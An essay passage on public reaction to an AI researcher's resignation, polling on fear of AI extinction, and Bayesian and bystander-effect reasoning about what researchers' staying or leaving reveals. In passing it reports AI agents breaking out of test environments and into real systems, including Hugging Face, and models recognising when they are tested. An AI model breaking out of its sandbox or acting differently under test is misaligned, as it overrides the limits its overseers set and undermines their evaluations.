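Derek Thompson best expresses the view that the researchers feel trapped. He writes that the leaders of AI are begging the world to make them slow down, while they work to speed up as much as they can. He had been reading the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged while they broke out of their test environment. He thought the essays and open letters of the people who build AI read like a model's written reasoning, which also doesn't always match what the model goes on to do. He finished that passage a few hours before the news of Coxon's resignation.

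In another example from the same week, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and its safety committee. Axios quotes him as writing that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and "most people could die". His new job is to oversee the company, not to train its models, so joining may be a sensible response to that fear. But it must have looked odd to someone who had just heard about Coxon.

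Thompson judges the researchers more harshly than the word "trapped" suggests. His imagined future species concludes that they were "delusional" as well as convinced that they had no choice. If that conviction is false, they partly made the trap themselves, and the view that they are trapped is not very different from the view that they are deluded.

### Why so many people heard Coxon

Coxon was a junior researcher who said little that more famous people hadn't said before him. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists at least four earlier departures or mass statements since 2023. By Axios' count, Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views by the end of the week, about 18 times as many as Jan Leike's in 2024. Mrinank Sharma's letter in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million in two days. These counts can include repeat views by the same person, but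 the gap is wide enough to need an explanation.

Lichtenberg's explanation is mostly that Coxon spoke at a time when people already disliked the industry. When Hinton left Google in 2023, most people were still astonished by ChatGPT. When Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI a year later, much of the public took it for boardroom drama. Opinion on data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on, turned hostile only in February and March 2026. By September, 77 percent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll were worried about higher electricity rates. In two other polls, at least 71 percent opposed a data centre in their area, which made data centres less popular than nuclear plants. Even governors who had welcomed the industry, the Republican Greg Abbott in Texas and the Democrat Josh Shapiro in Pennsylvania, had moved to pause or restrict building.

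He may also have been lucky. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible each time they hear it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. In an information cascade, by contrast, someone who sees a thousand people share a warning may reasonably trust their judgement above her own and share it too. But if 990 of them reasoned the same way, she is relying on only the first ten. Small accidents, such as which accounts share a post in its first hour, can decide whether a cascade starts. Cascades spread true claims as easily as false ones, so Lichtenberg concludes that Coxon's huge audience doesn't make him more credible than Hinton or Sharma.

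That conclusion is sound, but timing and luck probably don't explain all of the difference. Sharma's letter was vague, while Coxon named two companies and said what they were doing wrong. Within a day or so, Hubinger and other colleagues still at Anthropic confirmed that they shared his fear, and Lichtenberg himself lists this among the things that were new. People also had a real break-in by OpenAI's agents to think about.

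Some of the shock came from the numbers. Axios notes that inside a lab, a 10 percent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Other people hear it the way they would hear Boeing's head of safety say before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

### How politicians responded

Thompson writes that dozens of politicians around the world called for new safety rules. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had tried in 2025 to stop American states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited other senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on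 developing "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg says no earlier warning had brought such a quick response from both sides of politics.

The next week Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, said that "we need to pump the brakes" until there are rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing (Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026)). President Trump played down the fears and opposed a slowdown because he thought it would benefit China.

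The policies politicians favor depend partly on why they think researchers keep building AI despite their own warnings. A politician who thinks the warnings are marketing has no reason to act on them, and one who thinks they are a bid for regulation has a reason to oppose that bid. One who thinks no lab can stop on its own should want a rule that binds all of them. Sanders's ban would suit anyone who believes the warnings, whatever they think of the people who give them.

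Researchers' failure to ask for a shutdown can also make politicians doubt the danger. In an online exchange with a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, a campaigner for a worldwide halt said that labs talk about risk but conspicuously don't say "please shut everyone down including me". The campaigner had heard much the same from several elected officials. The officials seem to reason that lab staff would be begging someone to stop them if they really believed in the danger.

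The DeepMind researcher doubted that a few safety staff could change this when chief executives weren't saying it, and would have been shocked if more than 50 lab employees were willing to say it. The researcher explained that large companies usually let employees speak to the press only if they trust them to be careful, so listeners should assume that anyone representing a company is not fully speaking their mind. That is sensible advice, but a senator who hears a calm, technical interview can't know how much the speaker left out. The campaigner worried that such interviews give the false impression that scientists have things under control.

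A former OpenAI employee also described a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly while at the company. For a time, this person hardly cared whether they stayed or left, but was still scared of doing anything that might get them fired. So a researcher can keep quiet even if they don't doubt the danger and have little to lose.

Far more than 50 employees have since signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but it doesn't call for a halt. An official waiting for researchers to ask governments to shut down their labs has therefore heard that request from very few of them.

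### What the polls found

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico from September 13 to 15, less than a week after Coxon resigned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. That is about twice the 26 percent who thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, calls the doubters "a loud minority".

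Respondents had to choose between two motives that can easily go together, since an executive may believe a warning and also notice that it impresses investors. The question, as reported, also had no separate option for people who think the labs want favourable regulation.

People can believe that someone is sincere without trusting them. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 percent had a lot. Americans distrusted AI companies before Coxon resigned. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* describes a survey of 51,993 Americans that Anthropic paid for in late 2025. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, while 43 percent trusted independent experts (Leodex's *64% of Americans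 Fear AI Job Loss, Only 15% Trust AI Companies*).

CBS News (2026) asked in May what AI companies and developers were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. Seventy-eight percent said the companies wanted more power for themselves, and the same share said they wanted to replace human workers. But 71 percent also said they wanted scientific and medical advances. People could say yes to several motives, and many evidently did, so the public has a more complicated view of the industry than most commentators do.

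Pollsters have worded questions about the danger itself very differently. YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a later survey on the same worry. Yahoo News asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of registered voters by the magazine The Argument.

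| Date | People asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 (YouGov) | 20,810 adults | 46 percent concerned that AI will end the human race |
| November 2023 (YouGov) | 1,989 adults | 43 percent concerned |
| November–December 2024 (MarketingProfs) | 1,110 adults | 36 percent very or somewhat concerned |
| October 2025 (SmarterArticles) | 1,770 adults | 53 percent think it somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity |
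| May–June 2026 (Jain) | 3,008 registered voters | 27 percent think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI |
| Mid-September 2026 (The Express Tribune) | 2,064 adults | 63 percent see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity |
| Late September 2026 (Quinnipiac University) | US adults | 73 percent very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival |

The three figures from 2026 range from 27 to 73 percent, and most of that difference must come from how the questions were worded. Someone who puts the risk at 2 percent can truthfully say she is somewhat concerned, but she wouldn't call extinction likely. In the Politico poll, 17 percent of people said it was "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity. If they meant that it almost certainly will, they are far more pessimistic than Hubinger.

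Like the AI researchers in the London survey, the public worries more about people misusing AI than about AI acting by itself. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about autonomous agents. Fear of AI also seems to have little effect on how people vote or live. In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list. SmarterArticles describes people who read Hubinger's warning and, perhaps within the hour, asked a chatbot to draft an email. So researchers aren't the only people who fear AI and carry on as usual, though using a chatbot to draft an email does far less to bring the danger closer than training a model does.

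Most people want AI development to slow down, but fewer want it to stop. When the Politico poll offered a choice between pausing and continuing, 48 percent chose a pause and 31 percent chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47 percent preferred to slow down, and only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. The labs' own employees asked for something similar in July.

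### Whether opinion moved

Opinion had turned against AI before Coxon resigned, and it seems to have changed little in the weeks afterwards. In April 2025, 44 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure was 55 percent in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and 53 percent that September. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who held that view at 63 percent in February. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC put it at 64 percent in October, according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The comparison is rough, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents were unsure and hardly any of the AP-NORC respondents were.

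None of these repeated questions is about extinction, so they can't show whether the resignation changed opinion on that. YouGov has the best long series on extinction. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 to 61 percent between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. YouGov may have asked the 2026 question before Coxon resigned. If new evidence of danger had caused the rise, we might expect conservatives to have become at least slightly more worried too. The split fits better with Lichtenberg's idea that people's fears follow their feelings about the industry, although liberals and conservatives may also have heard different news.

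No published poll seems to isolate how researchers' actions affect public opinion. The Politico question comes closest, but it is about AI leaders, and as reported it leaves out the fact that the people giving the warnings are still building the systems. Someone who answered "marketing" may have been thinking of the researchers who stay, Anthropic's share listing, or only Sam Altman.

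## What does a researcher's staying tell an outsider about the risk?

People who see frightened researchers stay at the labs often conclude that the danger can't be very great. They infer first that those who stay aren't really afraid, because otherwise they would leave, and then that there is little to fear, because the people who know AI best aren't afraid. Either inference can fail without the other, since a terrified researcher may still stay and a calm one may misjudge the danger.

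### From conduct to belief

Suppose we think a researcher is as likely to be deeply worried as not, and then we learn that she has stayed at her lab for another year. We can use Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, to work out how far this should change our minds.

It is easiest to follow with a crowd. Imagine 200 researchers like her, 100 of them worried and 100 not. With invented numbers, say that 90 of the worried ones and 99 of the others stay. That makes 189 people who stay, of whom 90 are worried, or 48 percent. In symbols, with the upright bar meaning "given that":

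P(worried | stays) = P(worried) × P(stays | worried) / P(stays)

Here that is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.945, which again gives 48 percent. Her staying lowers the probability that she is worried by only two percentage points, because nearly everyone stays whether or not they are worried.

If only 20 of the 100 worried researchers would stay, 119 people remain and 20 of them are worried, so the probability falls to 17 percent. The table shows how much depends on this one number when 99 percent of the unworried stay:

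| Share of the worried who would stay | Chance that someone who stays is worried | Chance that someone who leaves is worried |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 90 percent | 48 percent | 91 percent |
| 50 percent | 34 percent | 98 percent |
| 20 percent | 17 percent | 99 percent |

People who find "they stay, so they can't mean it" convincing are assuming something like the bottom row of the table. Any reason, good or bad, that keeps frightened people at work moves us to a higher row. If most worried researchers think, like Hanna, that leaving would change nothing, their staying reveals very little. The same is true if they stay for the money, to beat a less careful lab, or because they enjoy the work. A critic who says that researchers would do anything for their shares therefore can't also treat their staying as proof that they aren't afraid.

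Nobody has measured what share of worried researchers stay. But more than 1,300 lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and news reports since July name only a handful of people who have left over safety. If at least 300 of the signers are deeply worried, well over 90% of them have stayed so far, unless many left quietly. That would put the labs near the top of the table, at least over a few months.

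An outsider can learn more from a researcher's staying for several years. Suppose half of researchers are worried at the start, and each year 90 percent of the worried and 99 percent of the others stay. After five years, 59 percent of the worried and 95 percent of the others are still there, so a researcher who has stayed that long has a 38 percent chance of being worried. This assumes that her views haven't changed. A researcher who became frightened last summer has had only a few months to act on it.

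For someone on a safety team, staying may even be weak evidence of worry. If 97 percent of worried safety researchers stay because they think the work is urgent, while 90 percent of calm ones stay and the rest leave for better-paid projects, then learning that a researcher stayed raises the probability that they are worried from 50 to 52 percent.

Voters are a real example of how little conduct can reveal about belief. In the poll that Jain describes, nearly all of them left AI off their list of top issues, whatever they thought of the danger. Learning that a voter left AI off therefore lowers the chance that she expects extinction from 27 percent to only 26.6 percent.

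An outsider who knew only that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger stayed would have guessed that they disagreed about the danger.

Most of the researchers whose staying puzzles people have also said that they are afraid, and an outsider should consider both facts. Suppose that 20 percent of worried researchers would publicly say they are afraid, and that 2 percent of unworried ones would say so to get attention or impress investors. Among our 200, that makes 20 sincere warnings and 2 insincere ones, so a researcher who gives a warning has a 91 percent chance of being worried. If 90 percent of the worried stay, learning that she has stayed lowers that chance to 90 percent. If only 20 percent of them stay, it is still 67 percent. This assumes that speaking out doesn't itself affect who stays, which isn't quite true, but staying could cancel out a warning only if the warning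 were already very weak evidence of worry.

When a warning is as explicit as Hubinger's, outsiders tend to question the speaker's character rather than the fear. If they are certain that a decent person would stop, and can't seriously doubt that the speaker is afraid, they can only question whether the speaker is decent. Cal Newport's anger at Anthropic's staff is an example. It may or may not be fair to them, but a judgement about their character gives no information about the danger.

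### What a departure reveals

Leaving is much better evidence of whether a researcher is worried than staying is. If 10 percent of worried researchers and 1 percent of unworried ones leave, 11 of our 200 researchers go, and 10 of those are worried. The probability that a researcher is worried therefore rises from 50 to 91 percent if they leave.

Seeing someone leave shifts our estimate much more than seeing someone stay, because leaving is much rarer. About 94.5 percent of the time we see someone stay and lower our estimate by a little over two percentage points, and 5.5 percent of the time we see someone leave and raise it by 41. The average change has to be zero, since otherwise we could have changed the estimate before looking. An outsider who gives great weight to every resignation and ignores everyone who stays will overestimate how worried people at the labs are. So will one who forgets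 that unworried people resign too. If 8 percent of the unworried leave each year instead of 1 percent, a departure raises the probability of worry only to 56 percent.

The cost of leaving helps to separate these cases. A costly signal is an act that supports a stated belief because it would be expensive for someone who did not hold that belief. If 20 percent of worried researchers and 10 percent of unworried ones would post a warning online, a post raises the probability that a researcher is worried from 50 to 67 percent. If 2 percent of worried researchers would give up most of their wealth to be free to speak, and only one unworried researcher in 5,000 would, that sacrifice raises the probability from 50 to 99 percent. Few worried researchers will make the sacrifice, so its absence is almost no evidence that a researcher is unworried.

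Chief executives give up less when they warn about AI. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, calling their warnings "part fundraising" and probably a little ego, though another executive thought the concern was genuine. If a chief executive who felt no fear would be just as likely to give the same warning, it shouldn't change anyone's view of the risk.

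Coxon's signal was fairly costly, since he gave up his Anthropic shares. He was also calling for a possible ban on making models more capable, which would presumably lower the value of his OpenAI shares, although a determined cynic could say those shares still let him profit from talk of all-powerful AI.

People who stay can also give evidence that they are worried by taking risks to say so. Hall writes in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that no public relations team would have approved Hubinger's post, which appeared while his employer was preparing to sell shares to the public. He risked annoying his colleagues, managers and future investors, and he would have had little reason to do that if he weren't worried.

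### When the average changes but nobody's mind does

The selection effect can also mislead an outsider who looks at a whole workforce. Suppose a lab has 300 worried and 700 unworried staff, and each year 30 percent of the worried and 5 percent of the others leave. After one year, 210 of the remaining 875 staff are worried, so their share has fallen from 30 percent to 24 percent. After two years, it is 19 percent.

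A journalist who polled the lab every year would see the share of worried staff fall by more than a third in two years, and might report that people who work with the latest models find them reassuring. If she interviewed the leavers instead, she would find 72 percent of them worried, and might report that insiders are terrified. Both groups come from the same 1,000 people, and 300 of them are worried throughout.

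She could avoid both mistakes by following the original 1,000 wherever they went. If frightened people avoid or leave a lab, a calm workforce there is weak evidence of safety. It would be stronger evidence if the same people had become calmer after seeing more of the technology.

### From belief to fact

Even if outsiders could read researchers' minds, they would learn only what researchers believe. Suppose we give even odds that frontier AI will end in catastrophe unless someone slows it down. If it will, say that 60 percent of researchers would be deeply worried by now. If it won't, 40 percent would be worried anyway, because they have read the same books and talked to the same people. Knowing for certain that a researcher is worried then raises the probability of catastrophe only to 60 percent, and knowing that she isn't lowers it only to 40. Joining this to the earlier figures gives:

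| What we learn about one researcher | Chance that she is worried | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| She stays, and 90 percent of the worried would | 48 percent | 49.5 percent |
| She stays, and 20 percent of the worried would | 17 percent | 43 percent |
| She leaves, as 10 percent of the worried and 1 percent of the others would | 91 percent | 58 percent |

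In the second row, the argument "they stay, so it can't be that dangerous" justifies lowering a 50 percent estimate of the risk by half a percentage point. An outsider who started at 10 percent would go down to 9.8 percent on hearing that the researcher stayed, and up to 13 percent on hearing that she left.

These results depend on how accurate researchers' fears are. If 95 percent of researchers would worry about a real danger and only 5 percent about an imaginary one, a single departure would raise an outsider's estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 50 to 87 percent. There are several reasons to think researchers are much less reliable than that.

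Many researchers got their fears from the same few sources. If ten researchers had each become worried independently, the 60 and 40 percent in the example would combine to make catastrophe 98 percent likely. If one book had convinced all ten, we would be back to 60 percent, because we would have learned only that the book is persuasive. Researchers at the labs are presumably somewhere in between. Those who read Eliezer Yudkowsky as teenagers have since seen a lot of models misbehave, but they also learned from him what to look for.

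The community is also close-knit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where video makers learned how to warn the public that AI could wipe out humanity. The venue is popular with a Bay Area community focused on that possibility. People who socialize mostly with others who share a fear hear new arguments for it but seldom meet anyone who could point out the flaws in those arguments.

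At the Harvard event where Kestin and Soares polled the audience, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 percent beforehand to 70 percent afterwards among the 89 people who answered both times. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the self-described experts, 20 percent lowered their estimate and none raised it. The newcomers may have heard good arguments for the first time, but AI models hadn't changed during the event, so people's estimates depend on which arguments they have heard lately as well as on the danger itself.

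Calm researchers also learn from each other and spend time with people who think as they do, and being calm is good for their careers. Outsiders who discount the frightened researchers' views because they live in a bubble should discount the calm ones' views about as much.

Researchers also know more about AI systems than about the society those systems will enter. Field counted people as AI experts if they had taken graduate-level courses in machine learning or had worked in it for at least a year. That definition is sensible for a survey, but this experience doesn't teach anyone how a government would react to an escaped model, or how hard it would be to kill eight billion people. A forecast of extinction depends both on those questions and on what a future model can do.

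Experts don't agree on which of AI's dangers to fear most. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose three kinds of harm from a list of 24, according to what most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by only 26.8 percent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 percent and dangerous capabilities in AI systems with 21.6 percent. If everybody had picked at random, each item would have got 12.5 percent. Unsafe use and overreliance came eighth as a concern but twentieth in severity when only people with relevant expertise rated it. The study suggests that experts may worry about whatever is most prominent outside their own field. The five-year horizon leaves out much of what frightens people like Hubinger, who was talking about a decade.

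Experts can agree about an incident and still disagree about what it means. Coxon and Hubinger see this year's break-ins by AI agents as early signs of a possible catastrophe. Artem Dinaburg, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the break-ins have "generally been security incidents", which better security practices might do more to prevent in the short run. He admitted that alignment looks much harder than his own work. In July, Anthropic mostly blamed its own operations for three incidents in which Claude broke into real systems during tests, but in September, after finding a fourth, it focused on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

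Insiders are most worth listening to about what they can see and others can't. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that models know when someone is testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Outside evaluators can check that observation, whereas his fear of extinction is a forecast. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but worried about what a company under pressure to race would do later. Giving up his shares makes it more credible that his worries are sincere, but doesn't make his predictions more accurate.

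### The smoke-filled room

Outsiders who judge a danger by what other people do are following a common habit. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. Of those who sat with two actors who ignored it, only 10 percent did. When all three people in the room were real participants, someone reported it in 38 percent of the groups. If each person had been as likely to act as a student alone, the figure would have been 98 percent.

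Afterwards, the students who had done nothing mostly said that they hadn't thought there was a fire. They had taken the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Each had seen the others sitting there and concluded that the smoke couldn't be dangerous, while the others were concluding the same from seeing them.

A companion study, *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), found that people can also fail to act when they believe the danger is real. Students in separate rooms talked over an intercom until one voice, which was actually a recording, seemed to have an epileptic seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85 percent went for help before it ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening. Many of those who did not go for help were trembling and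 asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. They believed there was an emergency but did not feel especially responsible for dealing with it.

One student does nothing because she has decided that the smoke is steam. Another is frightened for a stranger but does nothing because she hopes somebody else has gone for help. They look the same to an observer in the corridor. AI labs probably contain both kinds of people, so an outsider who sees only that a researcher stays can't tell whether she sees no danger or fears it and hopes somebody else will act.

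Later experiments support the general finding. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, set off a fire alarm while 150 people, one at a time, did a dull task on a screen. Half saw the real room and half saw a copy of it in virtual reality. Of the 50 who were alone, 26 left. When the person next to them ignored the alarm, 9 of 50 left, but 38 of 50 did when that person walked out.

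Kinateder and Warren also asked everyone to rate how much risk they had felt, from 0 to 100. The answers did not differ significantly between the three groups and did not help to predict who had left. So one stranger's behaviour had a large effect on what people did, while their own sense of danger had no clear effect. This is fairly direct evidence against inferring what people believe from what they do, though it is not conclusive, because a larger study might have found that those who left felt somewhat more at risk. Many of those wearing headsets also thought the alarm was part of the experiment.

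Fear matters more when a danger is obvious. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by a modest amount, about a third of a standard deviation, and by less in dangerous emergencies. The British Psychological Society describes one such experiment, in which participants saw a man start to attack a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50 percent of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6 percent of those with company. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44 and 40 percent.

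If this holds for AI, researchers staying at a lab is some evidence that the danger isn't obvious to them, but not that there is no danger. For most researchers, the danger is more like smoke from a vent than a man with his fists up. Some differences between the experiments and the labs make a researcher's staying more informative than a participant's, and others make it less. Participants had minutes to decide and mostly sat with strangers, while researchers have years and can ask their coworkers what they think. Fischer and colleagues found a weaker effect among people who knew each other. But a student who left the smoky room would have been safe from the smoke, while a researcher who leaves a lab is as exposed to a rogue superintelligence as she was before. She has less reason to leave, so her staying is weaker evidence about the risk.

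### Eating the mushrooms

In *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion* (2009), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people who learn from others need protection against being misled, because anyone can profess a belief they don't hold. They therefore look at conduct, and give more weight to a belief when the speaker does something that would be foolish for anyone who didn't hold it. For example, a man's claim that a certain blue mushroom is good to eat is more convincing if he eats one himself. Henrich used this to explain why religions with martyrs, fasts and vows of celibacy win converts. But the act needn't be a sacrifice for a sincere believer, since eating the mushroom does the man no harm if he is right.

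When an AI researcher keeps building the technology she warns about, her staying is weak evidence that she doubts the warning, because resigning wouldn't save her from a danger that would kill her wherever she worked. Inaction is a good reason to dismiss a warning when the speaker could escape the danger alone. For example, we would rightly ignore someone who called a mushroom deadly while chewing it, because if he believed that, he could save himself by spitting it out.

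Climate researchers have a similar problem, since one person's emissions make almost no difference to the climate. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) had 3,646 Americans read about a talk by a leading climate researcher. He advises the audience to use less energy and recommends one public policy, such as a carbon tax. Then somebody asks how much energy he uses at home. In half of the stories he has a modest house and a low energy bill, and in the other half a large house and a high bill. Each participant read one randomly chosen story.

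In the 2019 study, the frugal researcher scored 0.51 on a credibility scale from −1 to +1, and the wasteful one scored 0.07. People were also less likely to support the wasteful researcher's policy. The same team had found a similar credibility gap in 2016, with scores of 0.55 and 0.00. In that earlier work, the wasteful researcher also made people less willing to save energy themselves, whether or not they thought climate change was important.

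The loss of trust is probably smaller than the scale suggests. The scale averages six answers, including one on whether the researcher's behaviour is consistent with his advice, and people had just read a story in which it isn't. If that answer alone swung from full agreement to full disagreement, it would account for 0.33 of the 0.44-point gap. The measured effect on policy support doesn't have this flaw.

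A 2018 study of solar panels by Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues also supports Henrich's idea. In a campaign across 58 Connecticut towns, volunteers who had installed panels through the campaign recruited about 63 percent more households than volunteers who hadn't. Nobody randomly assigned volunteers to install panels, so those who did may have been keener and better at persuading people.

These findings suggest that the public will hold a researcher's job against her even if her leaving would change nothing, since it holds a climate scientist's heating bill against him. But the climate scientist was telling others to do what he hadn't done, while most worried AI researchers are asking governments for rules that would bind their own companies, which is less hypocritical. People may also forgive conduct that a job requires. Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* notes that participants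 cared more about a researcher's energy use at home than about his flights, although flying did far more damage, and Attari and colleagues suspect that many excused the flights as part of his work. It is hard to guess whether they would also excuse an AI researcher, since the work itself is the problem.

In a second experiment in 2019, a researcher with a large carbon footprint regained much of his credibility by shrinking that footprint. If the same is true of AI, people will probably forgive former builders such as Geoffrey Hinton and Coxon for what they built, and trust them more than colleagues who say the same things while still building AI.

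### Experiments on AI warnings

Research on AI warnings has mostly compared what the warnings are about rather than who gives them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab in March 2026, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Extinction scored lowest for willingness to act, at 14 out of 100. People may believe a warning and still not act on it, as voters do, so neither result shows that participants thought extinction unlikely.

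Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest to testing whether it matters who gives the warning. Participants in these focus groups turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. In July, the script said that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard the story, many were horrified by it, and a danger that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible.

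That response is reasonable, because a break-in is evidence about what AI systems do, and nobody has to guess at an executive's motives to understand it. But the groups were small, and Engagious also changed other parts of the script and did not randomly assign people to the two versions. The test also can't show whether conservatives distrusted the three men because they keep building AI, because they are rich, or for some other reason.

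No published experiment seems to have varied the job of the person giving an AI warning, though one would be cheap to run. Participants would all read the same warning but be randomly told that the speaker trains models at a lab, does safety research there, has resigned and given up shares, or never worked in the industry. They would then rate how sincere the speaker is and, separately, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The climate studies suggest that participants would rate the engineer who stays as much less sincere. If their estimates of the danger fell just as far, they would be treating the speaker's job as evidence about AI itself as well as about the speaker's sincerity.
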